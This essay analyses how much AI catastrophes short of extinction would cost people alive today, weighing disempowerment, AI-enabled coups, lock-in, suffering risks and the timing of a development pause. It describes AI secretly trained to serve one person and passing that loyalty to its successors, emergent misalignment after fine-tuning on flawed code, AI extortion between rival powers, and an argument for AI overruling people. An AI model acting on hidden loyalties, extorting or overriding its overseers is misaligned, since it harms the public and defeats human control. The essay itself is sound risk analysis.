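Desires can also change. If freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican freedom, calls this old objection devastating. It has less force against a desire theory of wellbeing, since a prisoner who has come to like prison probably is better off than one who hates it. But an AI that could edit people's desires could remove the inconvenient ones and satisfy the rest. Many desire theorists would answer that only desires formed without manipulation should count. On that view, deleting someone's wish for self-government would not make up for the loss of self-government.

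Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The list usually includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, and often autonomy, which means directing one's own life. On a theory that includes autonomy, a contented subject has lost something good but still has everything else on the list. Even if nothing else were worth having without autonomy, the weight of a year would only fall to zero. It would be negative only if subjection were so bad in itself that it outweighed the friendship, health and enjoyment.

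### The kindly master

Republican philosophers have thought most about people whom nobody mistreats but who are still not free. (The name comes from the Roman republic, not the American party.) They think a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in that person's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out one of their standard examples, a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. Republicans consider this slave unfree. If freedom were just the absence of interference, he would be largely free, and he would become freer as he learned to please his master. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

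Pettit makes the same point with a doorkeeper. All the doors in front of you are open, but the doorkeeper can close any of them at will. You can walk through whichever you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence, comparing people to pets, which are still pets even if their owners are kind. A friendly AI might consult people about everything and never want to harm them, but it would still dominate them because they couldn't overthrow it if it changed its mind. Sparrow predicts that people would try to please it, as pets try to please the people who feed them. Sparrow considers this a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, even if researchers could make it friendly.

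The usual objection is that domination is just an obscure term for insecurity. On this view, the problem with a kindly master is that he may not stay kind. Republicans reply that a master whose kindness was completely dependable would still be a master, and that people should want a master to have less power over them, not just to be nicer. That seems a good reply if the argument is about what freedom is. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also treats freedom as one good among others, and notes that a reform which limits a master's authority makes slaves freer without necessarily making them better off overall. Pettit likewise treats freedom as distinct from happiness. So the example of the kindly master shows that people ruled by a friendly AI would be unfree, but it doesn't establish how much worse a year of their lives would be.

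Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, denies that being dominated is always bad. In one of Luck's stories, the luxury that people get from AI corrupts them, and they set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their way of life. Luck thinks that an AI that would overrule them and stop the massacre is plainly better than one that could never act against their wishes. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't control, and few people want to abolish it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them when it is right to do so, but is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have that power.

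The story about aliens doesn't help much with a pace calculation, because the aliens are the ones who benefit. The comparison with parents is closer, since children themselves benefit from their parents' power. But a child's subjection ends after about eighteen years, and most parents are working toward that.

The security objection identifies what matters most for D, even if it misses what republicans mean by freedom. The survivors of a takeover would need kind treatment to last for 1,400 years, while a slave with a kindly master needs it to last for one ordinary lifetime.

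### Evidence from people with more and less control

In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment with 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home. Staff told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there, from arranging their rooms to choosing a film night, and gave each a plant to look after. The residents of another floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, 93% of the residents with more responsibility had improved overall, compared with 21% of the others. Over the next eighteen months, 15% of the first group and 30% of the second died.

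The difference in deaths is the more famous result, but it is weaker. Seven of 47 people died in one group and 13 of 44 in the other, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The two floors may also have differed in other ways. A related experiment by Richard Schulz is more worrying for people who would give up control they already have. Residents of a retirement home who could decide when student volunteers visited them did better than others while the visits lasted, but declined after the visits stopped.

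The ICECAP questionnaire for adults gives a rough idea of how much people value control compared with other things. In the British weights, going from full autonomy to none lowers the score by a little under a fifth of the scale, about as much as losing all achievement or all enjoyment. ICECAP scores aren't QALYs, but if a loss of roughly a fifth also applies to QALYs, a comfortable year without personal control has a weight of about 0.8, and 1,400 such years are worth 1,120 QALYs.

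An average like that hides the people who mind most, such as the hospital patients who rated dependence on a machine as no better than death. But those patients were picturing serious illness, and a healthy person with an overprotective AI would be much better off.

There is less evidence on whether a say in collective decisions makes people happier. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer used a survey of about 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote directly on far more questions than others. Other things being equal, people in the most democratic canton were 11 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied with their lives than people in the least democratic one. Foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less, which suggests some of the gain came from taking part and not just from better government. But later researchers found the effect largely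 disappeared once they controlled for language and religion. Even if the original result holds, it compares degrees of democracy among people who were all free and well off, so it can't show what losing democracy entirely would be like.

### People who already have almost no say

One objection to the whole discussion is that most people already have almost no influence over the world, yet most of them have lives well worth living. An equal share in humanity's decisions would be one part in 8.2 billion. Billions of people live under governments they can't vote out, and even in a democracy a single vote hardly ever decides anything.

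This objection is largely correct about the direct loss, and it also exposes an easy inconsistency. Bostrom's standard figure for never launching, 40 QALYs, counts ordinary years at full value, although most people have no real say in how the world is run. Anyone who discounts the years after a takeover because people have no collective say should discount most of today's years for the same reason. If Nesov is right, the years after a success need discounting too, because he expects people to live under superintelligent governance in any future in which humanity survives, even if alignment works perfectly. The loss would then be equally large in C and D, so it would do little to distinguish success from catastrophe.

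The objection leaves out the protection people get from being needed. A factory worker in a dictatorship has no vote, but his government wants him healthy enough to work and not so angry that he joins an uprising. He shares this protection with millions of others and has no influence of his own. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove it from both workers in dictatorships and voters in democracies. Their lives might not get worse on the day they lost it, but they would have nothing to protect them if their treatment worsened later. The loss therefore belongs in the annual risk of collapse, not in the weight of a comfortable year.

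Some people also care about belonging to a species that governs itself, much as fans care about a team whose results they can't affect. On a desire theory, satisfying this desire should count for something, but it seems unlikely to outweigh good health and good company for more than a few people.

### What the losses do to D

The table shows how the weight of a year without control affects the best launch date. It assumes that every catastrophe leaves everyone alive for 1,400 years, that the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and that people die at the 2025 rate while they wait.

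| Weight of a year without control | D | Equivalent risk in the death-only model | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 0% | none |
| 0.8 | 1,120 | 4% | none |
| 0.5 | 700 | 10% | 4.6 years |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 11.2 years |
| −0.1 | −140 | 22% | 12.1 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the weight is below about 0.7. If all catastrophes were of this comfortable kind, and if the nursing home and the questionnaire are any guide to how much people would mind, launching immediately would be best for living people. People who think a failed launch would most likely produce a kind AI therefore have a real argument for speed that the death-only calculation leaves out.

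Losing a share of long-run resources can bring back the case for waiting, but only up to a point. Someone with 1,400 years to live would die long before the stars burn out, and would presumably gain little from having two galaxies rather than one. But suppose that success could make life a thousand times as good, as in Bostrom's more hopeful cases, and only with resources that the AIs would otherwise keep. Then 1,400 comfortable years would be worth a thousandth of C, and comfortable disempowerment would be almost equivalent to death under the formula. It could never be worse than death, because a good life is still good when a much better one was possible. The same limit applies to losing a say in collective decisions, apart from the risk that this leads to worse treatment.

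Losing control over one's own life is the only one of these losses that could plausibly make D negative by itself. An AI might choose each person's partner, occupation and opinions, sincerely for their own good, and repair their bodies whenever they tried to die. By the AI's measurements, they would be doing very well. Some people, perhaps most, would adapt. The others could not escape, even by dying, but they would have to be numerous or very unhappy to outweigh everyone else in the average. If a quarter of people found such a life as bad as full health is good, and the rest gave it a weight of 0.8, D would still be +490.

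## Servitude and suffering under human rulers or misaligned AI

D can fall far below zero only if someone, or some AI, has a reason to keep many people alive in conditions worse than death.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Most of the victims would be digital minds or people born much later, who don't belong in a calculation about people alive today. But some of the mechanisms they describe could also harm the present population. People could fall under rulers who command obedient AI, or survive under an AI that has learned human values imperfectly. An AI might also use their suffering, for example to put pressure on a rival.

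### Seizing power with AI

Nobody has ever been able to take over a country alone, because a coup needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to run the country afterwards. Any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

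The most obvious danger is that a leader, such as a president or the chief executive of an AI company, replaces soldiers or staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally and not to the law. Such loyalty would be harder to detect if a developer secretly trained an AI to serve one person while it appeared to serve everybody. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might then buy them without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself, which would give it the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers that its opponents lacked.

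The economist Patrick Francois argues that even if machines did everything better than humans, humans would still have the "almost political" job of managing the machines. Rulers might therefore be unable to do without people entirely. If the job took thousands of people with different loyalties, a ruler would have to keep their support. But a ruler who trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems would need very few human managers, so the job would offer protection only if the law, or the ruler's own distrust of machines, kept many people in it.

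### Why such a regime could last

Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed about one in ten. A ruler whose guards, police and ministers were all obedient AI systems would have few insiders to fear.

Death eventually removes any ruler who isn't removed some other way. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan points out that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism softened after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. Many of the political prisoners who survived Stalin's camps went home within three years of his death. Caplan also thinks that richer and freer countries undermined these regimes, because even the regimes' own leaders could see by comparison that their system was failing.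 Neither pressure would act on a ruler who didn't age and governed the whole world, because there would be no need for a successor and no other country for comparison.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a dominant group could store a precise record of its goals, protect the record against copying errors, and have AI systems interpret and enforce it for millions of years. Only the first 1,400 years matter to a calculation about living people. The paper shows that such rule is technically feasible, but not that it is likely. Rulers could quarrel, lose interest, or face rivals with AI of their own.

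A permanent regime could be kind. If it were cruel, though, its prisoners would not have the hope that has kept many others going, that the tyrant will die first.

### What rulers would want from people they don't need

In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, cousin_it's warning about servitude led to a longer exchange about rulers' motives. The sceptic who saw no economic reason for servitude once machines did all the work thought the outcome would depend on whether the rich and powerful are sadistic or "merely mostly selfish". The sceptic thought most were mostly selfish, meaning they would help the poor if it were trivially cheap or put their name on a building, but not if it noticeably reduced their spending on luxuries such as yachts. For someone who owned the output of a fully automated economy, keeping eight billion people in comfort might take a smaller share of their wealth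 than a yacht takes of a billionaire's today.

cousin_it's answer, that powerful people want to dominate others and not necessarily to hurt them, drew on a childhood memory of going to a restaurant with waiters for the first time and feeling that being served was partly "an ugly dominance ritual". Kings who made their subjects say "Your Majesty" wanted more of the same thing.

Another participant questioned whether dominance and sadism would stay separate. They argued that if robots supply everything in abundance, the poor will be badly off only if a ruler deliberately makes them so, and a ruler who does that to enjoy the contrast is a sadist. This participant doubted that today's technology leaders would go so far, noting that many people who play the video game Minecraft with unlimited powers don't torture the villagers. A reader who sided with cousin_it admitted to having tortured the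 villagers and thought that plenty of other people couldn't be trusted with such power either. The same reader also brought up veganism, since most people could spare animals a great deal of suffering with little sacrifice but don't.

The sceptic asked what would happen to people. cousin_it suggested that rulers might make them fight staged wars, alter their minds so that they enjoyed serving, breed them selectively or sell them to one another, but admitted to having no particular scenario in mind. cousin_it had a better answer to the argument from charity. Somebody had once proposed that kind rulers would set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. cousin_it asked why most of the powerless would end up in those rather than in territory belonging to someone less kind, and got no reply.

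That question matters because the powerless would be unable to move from one ruler's territory to another's. If a hundred people divided the world between them and ninety-five were kind, about 5% of everyone alive could still be trapped under the other five. The kind rulers could rescue them, but perhaps only by starting a war.

The desire for dominance supports fears of mass misery less than cousin_it suggests. A ruler can enjoy the deference of only so many people in person, and even ten thousand courtiers would be a tiny fraction of humanity. The ruler might also prefer being adored by comfortable subjects, as the emperor of the brainwashed utopia is, to being hated by miserable ones. A ruler who wants dominance would probably deny people freedom, but would need another motive to make them wish they were dead.

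### What the record of autocracies supports

That most people under today's autocracies have lives worth living is weak evidence about life under rulers with AI, because today's autocrats still need their subjects. A commenter on *Varieties of doom* argues that humanism grew out of this need, as ordinary people became more valuable to armies and economies. How rulers treat people they do not need is better evidence.

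Oil states come closest, because their rulers can get rich without most of the population. In Qatar, citizens pay no income tax and have free schooling, free health care and a good chance of a well-paid government job. Foreign workers, who greatly outnumber them, get much less. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per head after an oil boom began in the 1990s, but about three quarters of its population were still poor in 2006, while the president's son was acquiring sports cars and a mansion in Paris. The sceptic's claim therefore holds for some selfish rulers and not for others. Sharing would cost rulers much less after superintelligence than it would have cost Equatorial Guinea's ruling family, but that family could easily have afforded to do more than it did.

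Most people in Equatorial Guinea suffered neglect, which is bad for D only up to a point. Sotala and Gloor cite research in the slums of Calcutta, where people were less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than an outsider might guess. They took pleasure in their families and prayer. Neglected people would mostly live short lives with a value somewhat above zero.

cousin_it is right that servitude doesn't need an economic reason. Orlando Patterson (1982), in *Slavery and Social Death*, compared slavery across dozens of societies and found many in which owners kept slaves largely for prestige, and some in which the slaves produced little. Modern figures point the same way. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that 50 million people were living in modern slavery. About 22 million of them were in forced marriages, and more than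 six million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation. A robot can replace a forced labourer in a brick kiln. It's much less clear that robots would replace these victims, since for some of the people who control them, having power over another human being may be part of the attraction.

Deliberate cruelty towards a whole population is rarer. North Korea is probably the most repressive state in the world, and in 2014 a United Nations commission estimated that it held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps, less than half a per cent of its population. Prisoners go hungry, do forced labour and are tortured, and the state has imprisoned whole families for one member's offence. Much of this cruelty is meant to frighten everyone else, and a ruler with perfect surveillance and an army of machines would have less need to frighten people.

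Neither side of the exchange discussed the desire to punish, which may be more dangerous than a love of dominance. Sotala and Gloor note that many people today believe criminals should suffer severely. A ruler who believed that political enemies, heretics or the old elite deserved the same wouldn't need to enjoy their pain to inflict it. Life extension would also remove the limit that a natural lifespan puts on punishment.

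Rulers also aren't a random sample of humanity. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, 2020) argues that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative and sadistic traits are more likely than others to seek power and to get it, especially in unstable times. Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits. This counts against the sceptic's argument, which was about ordinary selfish people.

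Suppose a lasting world regime held 0.4% of people in camps, about North Korea's proportion, and kept them alive for 1,400 years at a weight of −10. Averaged over everyone, the camps would contribute −56 QALYs. If everyone else lived as long at a weight of only 0.05, they would contribute about +70, and D would still be positive. Such an average is a poor way to express what is wrong with the camps. But the calculation implies that under human rulers, the sign of D depends mainly on how the ordinary subject lives, unless cruelty reaches a far larger share of people than it does even in North Korea.

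### An AI that gets human values nearly right

An AI could also keep people alive because it values human life, but make them miserable because its other aims are wrong. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term for this, "flawed realization". They give the example of people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might cause were worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from everything people have ever defended could give too much weight to an idea like that, or to the belief that suffering is noble, and might then cure every fatal disease but refuse to treat pain.

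An AI with a flawed goal would presumably apply it to everybody at once and keep doing so, whereas a cruel ruler has limited attention and may die or relent. A near miss could therefore be much worse for D than a dictatorship, even if it is much less likely.

In the extreme case, an AI that accurately represents what people value and tries to maximise it could, through an error as small as a flipped sign, minimise it instead. A harmless version of this has already happened. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model with a reward for text that people liked and a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. A bug reversed the sign of both. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing fluently and learned to produce the text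 people had rated lowest, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humans. One interpretation is that a model that has learned what a good assistant is like has also learned what a bad one is like, and that a small amount of further training can switch it from one to the other. These were only written answers, though, and a model that writes a threat doesn't necessarily have a lasting wish to carry it out.

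Sotala and Gloor report that Yudkowsky has proposed designing AI so that it never contains a full account of human values. No simple error could then direct it towards outcomes worse than death, because it would lack the information needed to identify them. It may be too late for that approach, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people love and fear. An AI that knew too little about human values to identify such outcomes would also have trouble giving people 1,400 good years.

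The worst near misses should be the easiest to catch. Ziegler's team saw what had gone wrong as soon as they looked, and a system with goals opposite to people's would fail almost any test unless it was capable enough to hide them. Smaller flaws are more likely to get through, such as an AI that gives slightly too much weight to keeping people safe or obedient, and most of these would lead to lives that are frustrating but better than death. Grace's comparison with image generators, which hardly ever leave out a nose, also suggests that errors in learned values would usually be mild. These arguments don't rule out a terrible near miss, but together they are a reason to think that such outcomes make up a small part of near misses, even if near misses are common (and they may become more common as safety work partly succeeds).

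### Suffering that is useful to an AI

Factory farming causes vast suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012. They also give West's hopeful interpretation that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people are cruel when cruelty is the easiest way to get what they want, so better technology tends to end the cruelty. Meat grown from cells could replace farms, just as machines have reduced the demand for slaves.

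Technology has sometimes increased the demand for forced labour, however. Better ships made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, did one part of the work and made forced labour on the rest more valuable. It made growing cotton so profitable that slavery spread across the American South, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

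An AI in Bales's Goldilocks zone, able to overpower people but with too few robots, might also force people to work. This could be horrible, but it would probably be brief, because robots could soon build more robots. An AI might keep some people for medical or psychological experiments, but it would be very unlikely to need eight billion, and it could probably learn more from models of people than from real ones.

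### Threats between rival powers

A power that can't defeat its rival outright may threaten something the rival cares about. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates suffering to extort concessions from an opponent who wants to prevent it. Living people would make good hostages only against an opponent that cares about them, so this type of suffering is most likely when at least one side is a well-aligned AI or a human government that wants to protect its citizens.

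If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton (2020) studies why bargaining might fail even between very capable AI systems. Each side may misjudge what the other is willing to bear, or may be unable to make a credible promise. One side may also commit in advance never to give in to threats while the other commits always to carry them out. AI systems might be much better than governments at binding themselves in this way, which would help them keep agreements but would also make such a conflict harder to stop.

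Tobias Baumann has suggested giving an AI a surrogate goal, which would make it dislike something pointless, such as the existence of a metal ball of one exact size, as much as it dislikes harm to people. A rival could then threaten to make the ball, and if the threat failed and the rival carried it out, the result would be a metal ball instead of harm to people. This works only if the rival believes the threat is as effective as one against people. A government couldn't do the same, because it has no convincing way to adopt such a goal.

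Threats of this kind needn't ruin the hostages' lives. The nuclear powers have threatened one another's cities for decades, and the people in those cities have mostly lived good lives. If a threat failed and was carried out, inflicting suffering would be useful to the threatener only while the conflict lasted. A victor would no longer need to torture anyone for leverage, although a stalemate could prolong the danger for centuries.

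### Published estimates

Hardly anyone has quantified these outcomes. Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks are about as probable as extinction, but their case rests on plausible mechanisms and includes no figure. Their claim also covers digital minds, so it is little help in estimating how likely people alive today are to suffer.

In 2008, well before today's AI, Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand at 5%, an answer he calls guesswork. He thought the chance would be 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. A government that arose in, say, 2700 would come too late to matter to most people alive now unless they had life extension. The estimate also covers only the chance of totalitarian control, not how much people would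 suffer under it.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace led, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Their answers don't give a probability, since someone can be extremely concerned about an outcome with a 2% chance. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* considers perpetual impoverishment and oppression by AI systems less likely than people living comfortably on a small share of the world's income, but gives no probability. There seems to be no published estimate of how likely near misses that torment living people are, or threats carried out against them.

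### How a rare outcome can dominate

Each kind of suffering adds to D an amount equal to its share of all catastrophes multiplied by the share of living people it affects, the years it lasts, and the weight of each year. The figures below are invented to show how this product varies, and everyone else caught in a catastrophe is counted as dead.

| Outcome | Share of catastrophes | People affected | Years | Weight | Contribution to D |
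|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent prison camps | 30% | 0.4% | 1,400 | −10 | −17 |
| Forced labour until robots take over | 10% | 50% | 5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Torture of hostages in a war | 5% | 10% | 5 | −10 | −0.25 |
| Near miss that torments everyone | 1% | 100% | 1,400 | −10 | −140 |

The near miss is the rarest outcome in the table but accounts for almost 90% of the total. Forced labour and hostage-taking add little to it because they end within a few years. Most of the effort in estimating D should therefore go to outcomes that are both lasting and universal, although a war between AI powers is much easier to imagine.

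The same product makes the result sensitive to the share of catastrophes that the near miss makes up. With safety progress of 10% a year, and provided that some wait was already worthwhile, the near miss alone lengthens the best wait by about eleven months if it makes up one catastrophe in a hundred. The extra wait is 6.6 years if it makes up one in ten, and about five weeks if it makes up one in a thousand. Nothing published supports a confident choice between these figures.

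### The objection from tiny probabilities

Many people distrust arguments that let a remote chance of something dreadful decide what to do. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) is a well-known illustration. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him a quadrillion or more extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Similarly, anyone could block any technology by describing a bad enough hell and insisting that its probability isn't quite zero.

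One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, because such a man doesn't worry about it. But the near miss in the table is more likely than that. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and one catastrophe in a hundred is a near miss of this kind, its probability is one in 500. That is twenty times Buffon's threshold, and people routinely insure against less likely events.

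A threshold's effect also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A reader could split the near miss into a thousand specific hellish outcomes, each with a probability of one in 500,000, and then ignore them all. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every consistent way of ranking gambles has uncomfortable implications. It must either favor giving up a sure good for a minuscule chance of something vastly better, or sometimes favor refusing a vastly larger prize because it comes with a minuscule extra risk.

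In a calculation about living people, the stakes are large but limited, so tiny probabilities of extreme suffering don't dominate the result. If nobody lives longer than about 1,400 years and no year is worse than −10 QALYs, the worst possible life is worth −14,000 QALYs. A one-in-a-million chance of that life lowers a person's expected total by 0.014 QALYs, or about five days of healthy life. Tiny probabilities dominate only if lives can be almost endless or suffering has no lower limit, and on those assumptions a tiny chance of paradise would be an equally strong argument for launching.

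The rest of the objection is that we know too little about the near miss to put a number on it. Someone who writes 1% in the table has very little evidence for it, and a policy of waiting an extra eleven months on that basis looks more precise than it is. But a death-only calculation also relies on a guess, because it gives the near miss a value of exactly zero, which is among the hardest numbers to defend.

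## Whether slower development would reduce these harms

The formula with a single D assumes that safety work reduces the risk of every kind of catastrophe at the same rate. But alignment research might sharply reduce the risk of extinction without reducing the risk from a president who commands an obedient robot army.

### Several harms at once

Give each harm k its own probability p_k, its own value v_k (the QALYs a living person can expect after it) and its own yearly rate of decline r_k. If the harm becomes more likely with time, r_k is negative. Launching is then worth C minus the sum of p_k(C − v_k) over all the harms, and the same steps as before show that waiting a little longer pays as long as

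Σ (B + r_k) × p_k × (C − v_k) > B(C − A)

where Σ means adding up over the harms. The product p_k(C − v_k) is the expected loss from one harm, and r_k is the rate at which waiting reduces it. B appears on the left because people who die during the wait miss less if the launch might have gone badly anyway. So even a harm that stays constant lengthens the wait a little. A harm shortens the wait only if it grows faster than B, which is 2.5% a year on Bostrom's standard figures.

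This example combines the usual 20% risk of extinction, which falls by 10% a year, with a 5% risk of servitude, which has a value of −1,400. The right side of the inequality is 34. Extinction contributes 36.5 to the left side, which is enough by itself to justify the familiar wait of eight months. Servitude adds 18.3 if its risk falls at the same rate as extinction and 3.5 if its risk stays constant. If its risk grows at a continuous rate of 5% a year, servitude subtracts 3.5. The total is then 33, which is less than 34, so launching now is best.

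| Risk of servitude | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at the 2025 death rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 11.2 years |
| 5%, falling by 10% a year | 4.5 years | 15.0 years |
| 5%, constant | 1.7 years | 12.3 years |
| 5%, growing by 5% a year | none | 5.6 years |

In the last three rows, servitude is equally bad and equally likely today, and only how that likelihood changes over time differs. At Bostrom's death rate, the best wait is either four and a half years or zero, depending on that change. At the actual death rate, some wait is worthwhile in every row, though it is half as long if the risk of servitude grows.

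### Alignment work and near misses

The usual argument for delay is that it would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used to think this made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Current models can do both, and Amodei now believes that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom similarly holds that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the real system. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

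Amodei doesn't estimate how fast this progress would be. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, a 20% risk would justify waiting 2.6 years instead of eight months if a year of work halved the risk.

Near misses may not decline along with the other harms, because they result from partial alignment. This may be the most serious objection to assuming that all harms would fall together, though Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire doesn't include it.

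Suppose safety work turns some of the extinctions it prevents into near misses, each with a value of −1,400 QALYs, and the rest into successes. Compared with extinction, each success gains 1,400 QALYs and each near miss loses 1,400, so safety work does more harm than good if over half of the prevented extinctions become near misses. If near misses have a weight of −10, and so a value of −14,000, that threshold falls to one in eleven.

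A smaller share can still shorten the best wait. With near misses valued at −1,400 and the 2025 death rate, the best wait falls from 11.2 years to 5.7 if a quarter of prevented extinctions become near misses. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting gains so little that a share of 5% reduces the best wait to zero.

These break-even shares are probably well above the real ones. They apply only to near misses that are worse than death, which are probably a small part of the total. A milder near miss is still better for living people than extinction. Researchers can also go on to fix near misses, so the danger should rise for a while and then fall. A short delay is therefore harder to defend than the smooth curves in Bostrom's model suggest, because AI systems might be launched when they are good enough to keep people alive but not yet good enough to treat them well.

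Much also depends on what researchers do with the extra time. Baumann's surrogate goals are meant to make threats against people harmless, and a year spent on work like that could lower the risk of the worst outcomes faster than the risk of extinction. But if researchers spent the year only on getting AI to follow instructions, that would do nothing to stop a cruel ruler from instructing it to harm people.

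### Laws, institutions and sudden leads

A delay could give people time to pass laws against misuse of AI by those who control it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei makes a similar point about time for public deliberation in his September essay.

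But time alone doesn't produce laws. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column published eleven weeks after that essay, reported no new laws and no real enforcement. States had done more. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called those laws the strongest in the country so far. But they also wrote that coordinated pacing by the companies was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they had little faith in their own laws to prevent one.

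Delay might help more by keeping rivals close together. Once AI systems do most AI research, a company with a one-month lead has better AI researchers than its competitors and can use them to extend that lead to a year. A slower pace gives competitors, governments and auditors a better chance of keeping up, which makes it less likely that one group ends up with AI that nobody else can resist.

Whether slower development would reduce these harms depends on when the delay happens. Bostrom prefers a pause once a developer already has a capable system, so one company or government would have a superintelligence for months while no one else did. This is the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. The pause may therefore be the quickest way to reduce the risk of extinction, but it may also increase the risk of a coup. The developer could lower the risk of a coup by letting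 outsiders supervise how its staff use the system, but someone would have to write the rules for this before the pause begins.

A delay before a company may use a new model for its own research also holds back people inside the company, so the gap between them and everyone else doesn't widen while the public waits.

### The dangers of enforcing a pause

Bostrom discusses pauses in a section on the theory of second best, the branch of economics that studies what to do when the ideal policy is unattainable. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and measures to delay a launch can themselves do harm. Several of the dangers Bostrom lists would make servitude more likely, including an oppressive control apparatus, a military exempt from the pause, and work moving underground or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during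 the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends.

A sudden leap in AI capabilities would affect not only safety but also who holds power, since whoever started first would have the best chance of a decisive lead.

People who want a halt can answer the point about a control apparatus by noting that training the most advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could watch chip factories and data centres and leave ordinary people alone, much as nuclear inspectors watch reactors and enrichment plants. This is a good answer for a pause of a few years, but it gets weaker as the pause gets longer, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which superintelligence eventually runs on consumer hardware. Preventing that would mean policing personal computers or, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, banning some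 kinds of research.

The danger of militarisation is also a weaker objection to a pause than it first appears, because governments have strong reasons to take over powerful AI with or without one. A pause would cause such a takeover only if it stopped civilian work and exempted the military. Bostrom notes that an international ban without exemptions would avoid the problem, but it would leave no country where work could continue if the ban became permanent.

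At the 2025 death rate, waiting 11.2 years for a 20% risk to fall raises a person's expected total from 1,120 QALYs to about 1,216. This gain could be cancelled by the risk that enforcing the pause creates a lasting tyranny. If the tyranny never launched superintelligence and gave everyone 40 more years at a weight of −1, the pause would still do more good than harm as long as the chance of such a tyranny was below about 8%. If the tyranny later got superintelligence and kept its subjects alive for 1,400 years at the same weight, the limit would be about 4%.

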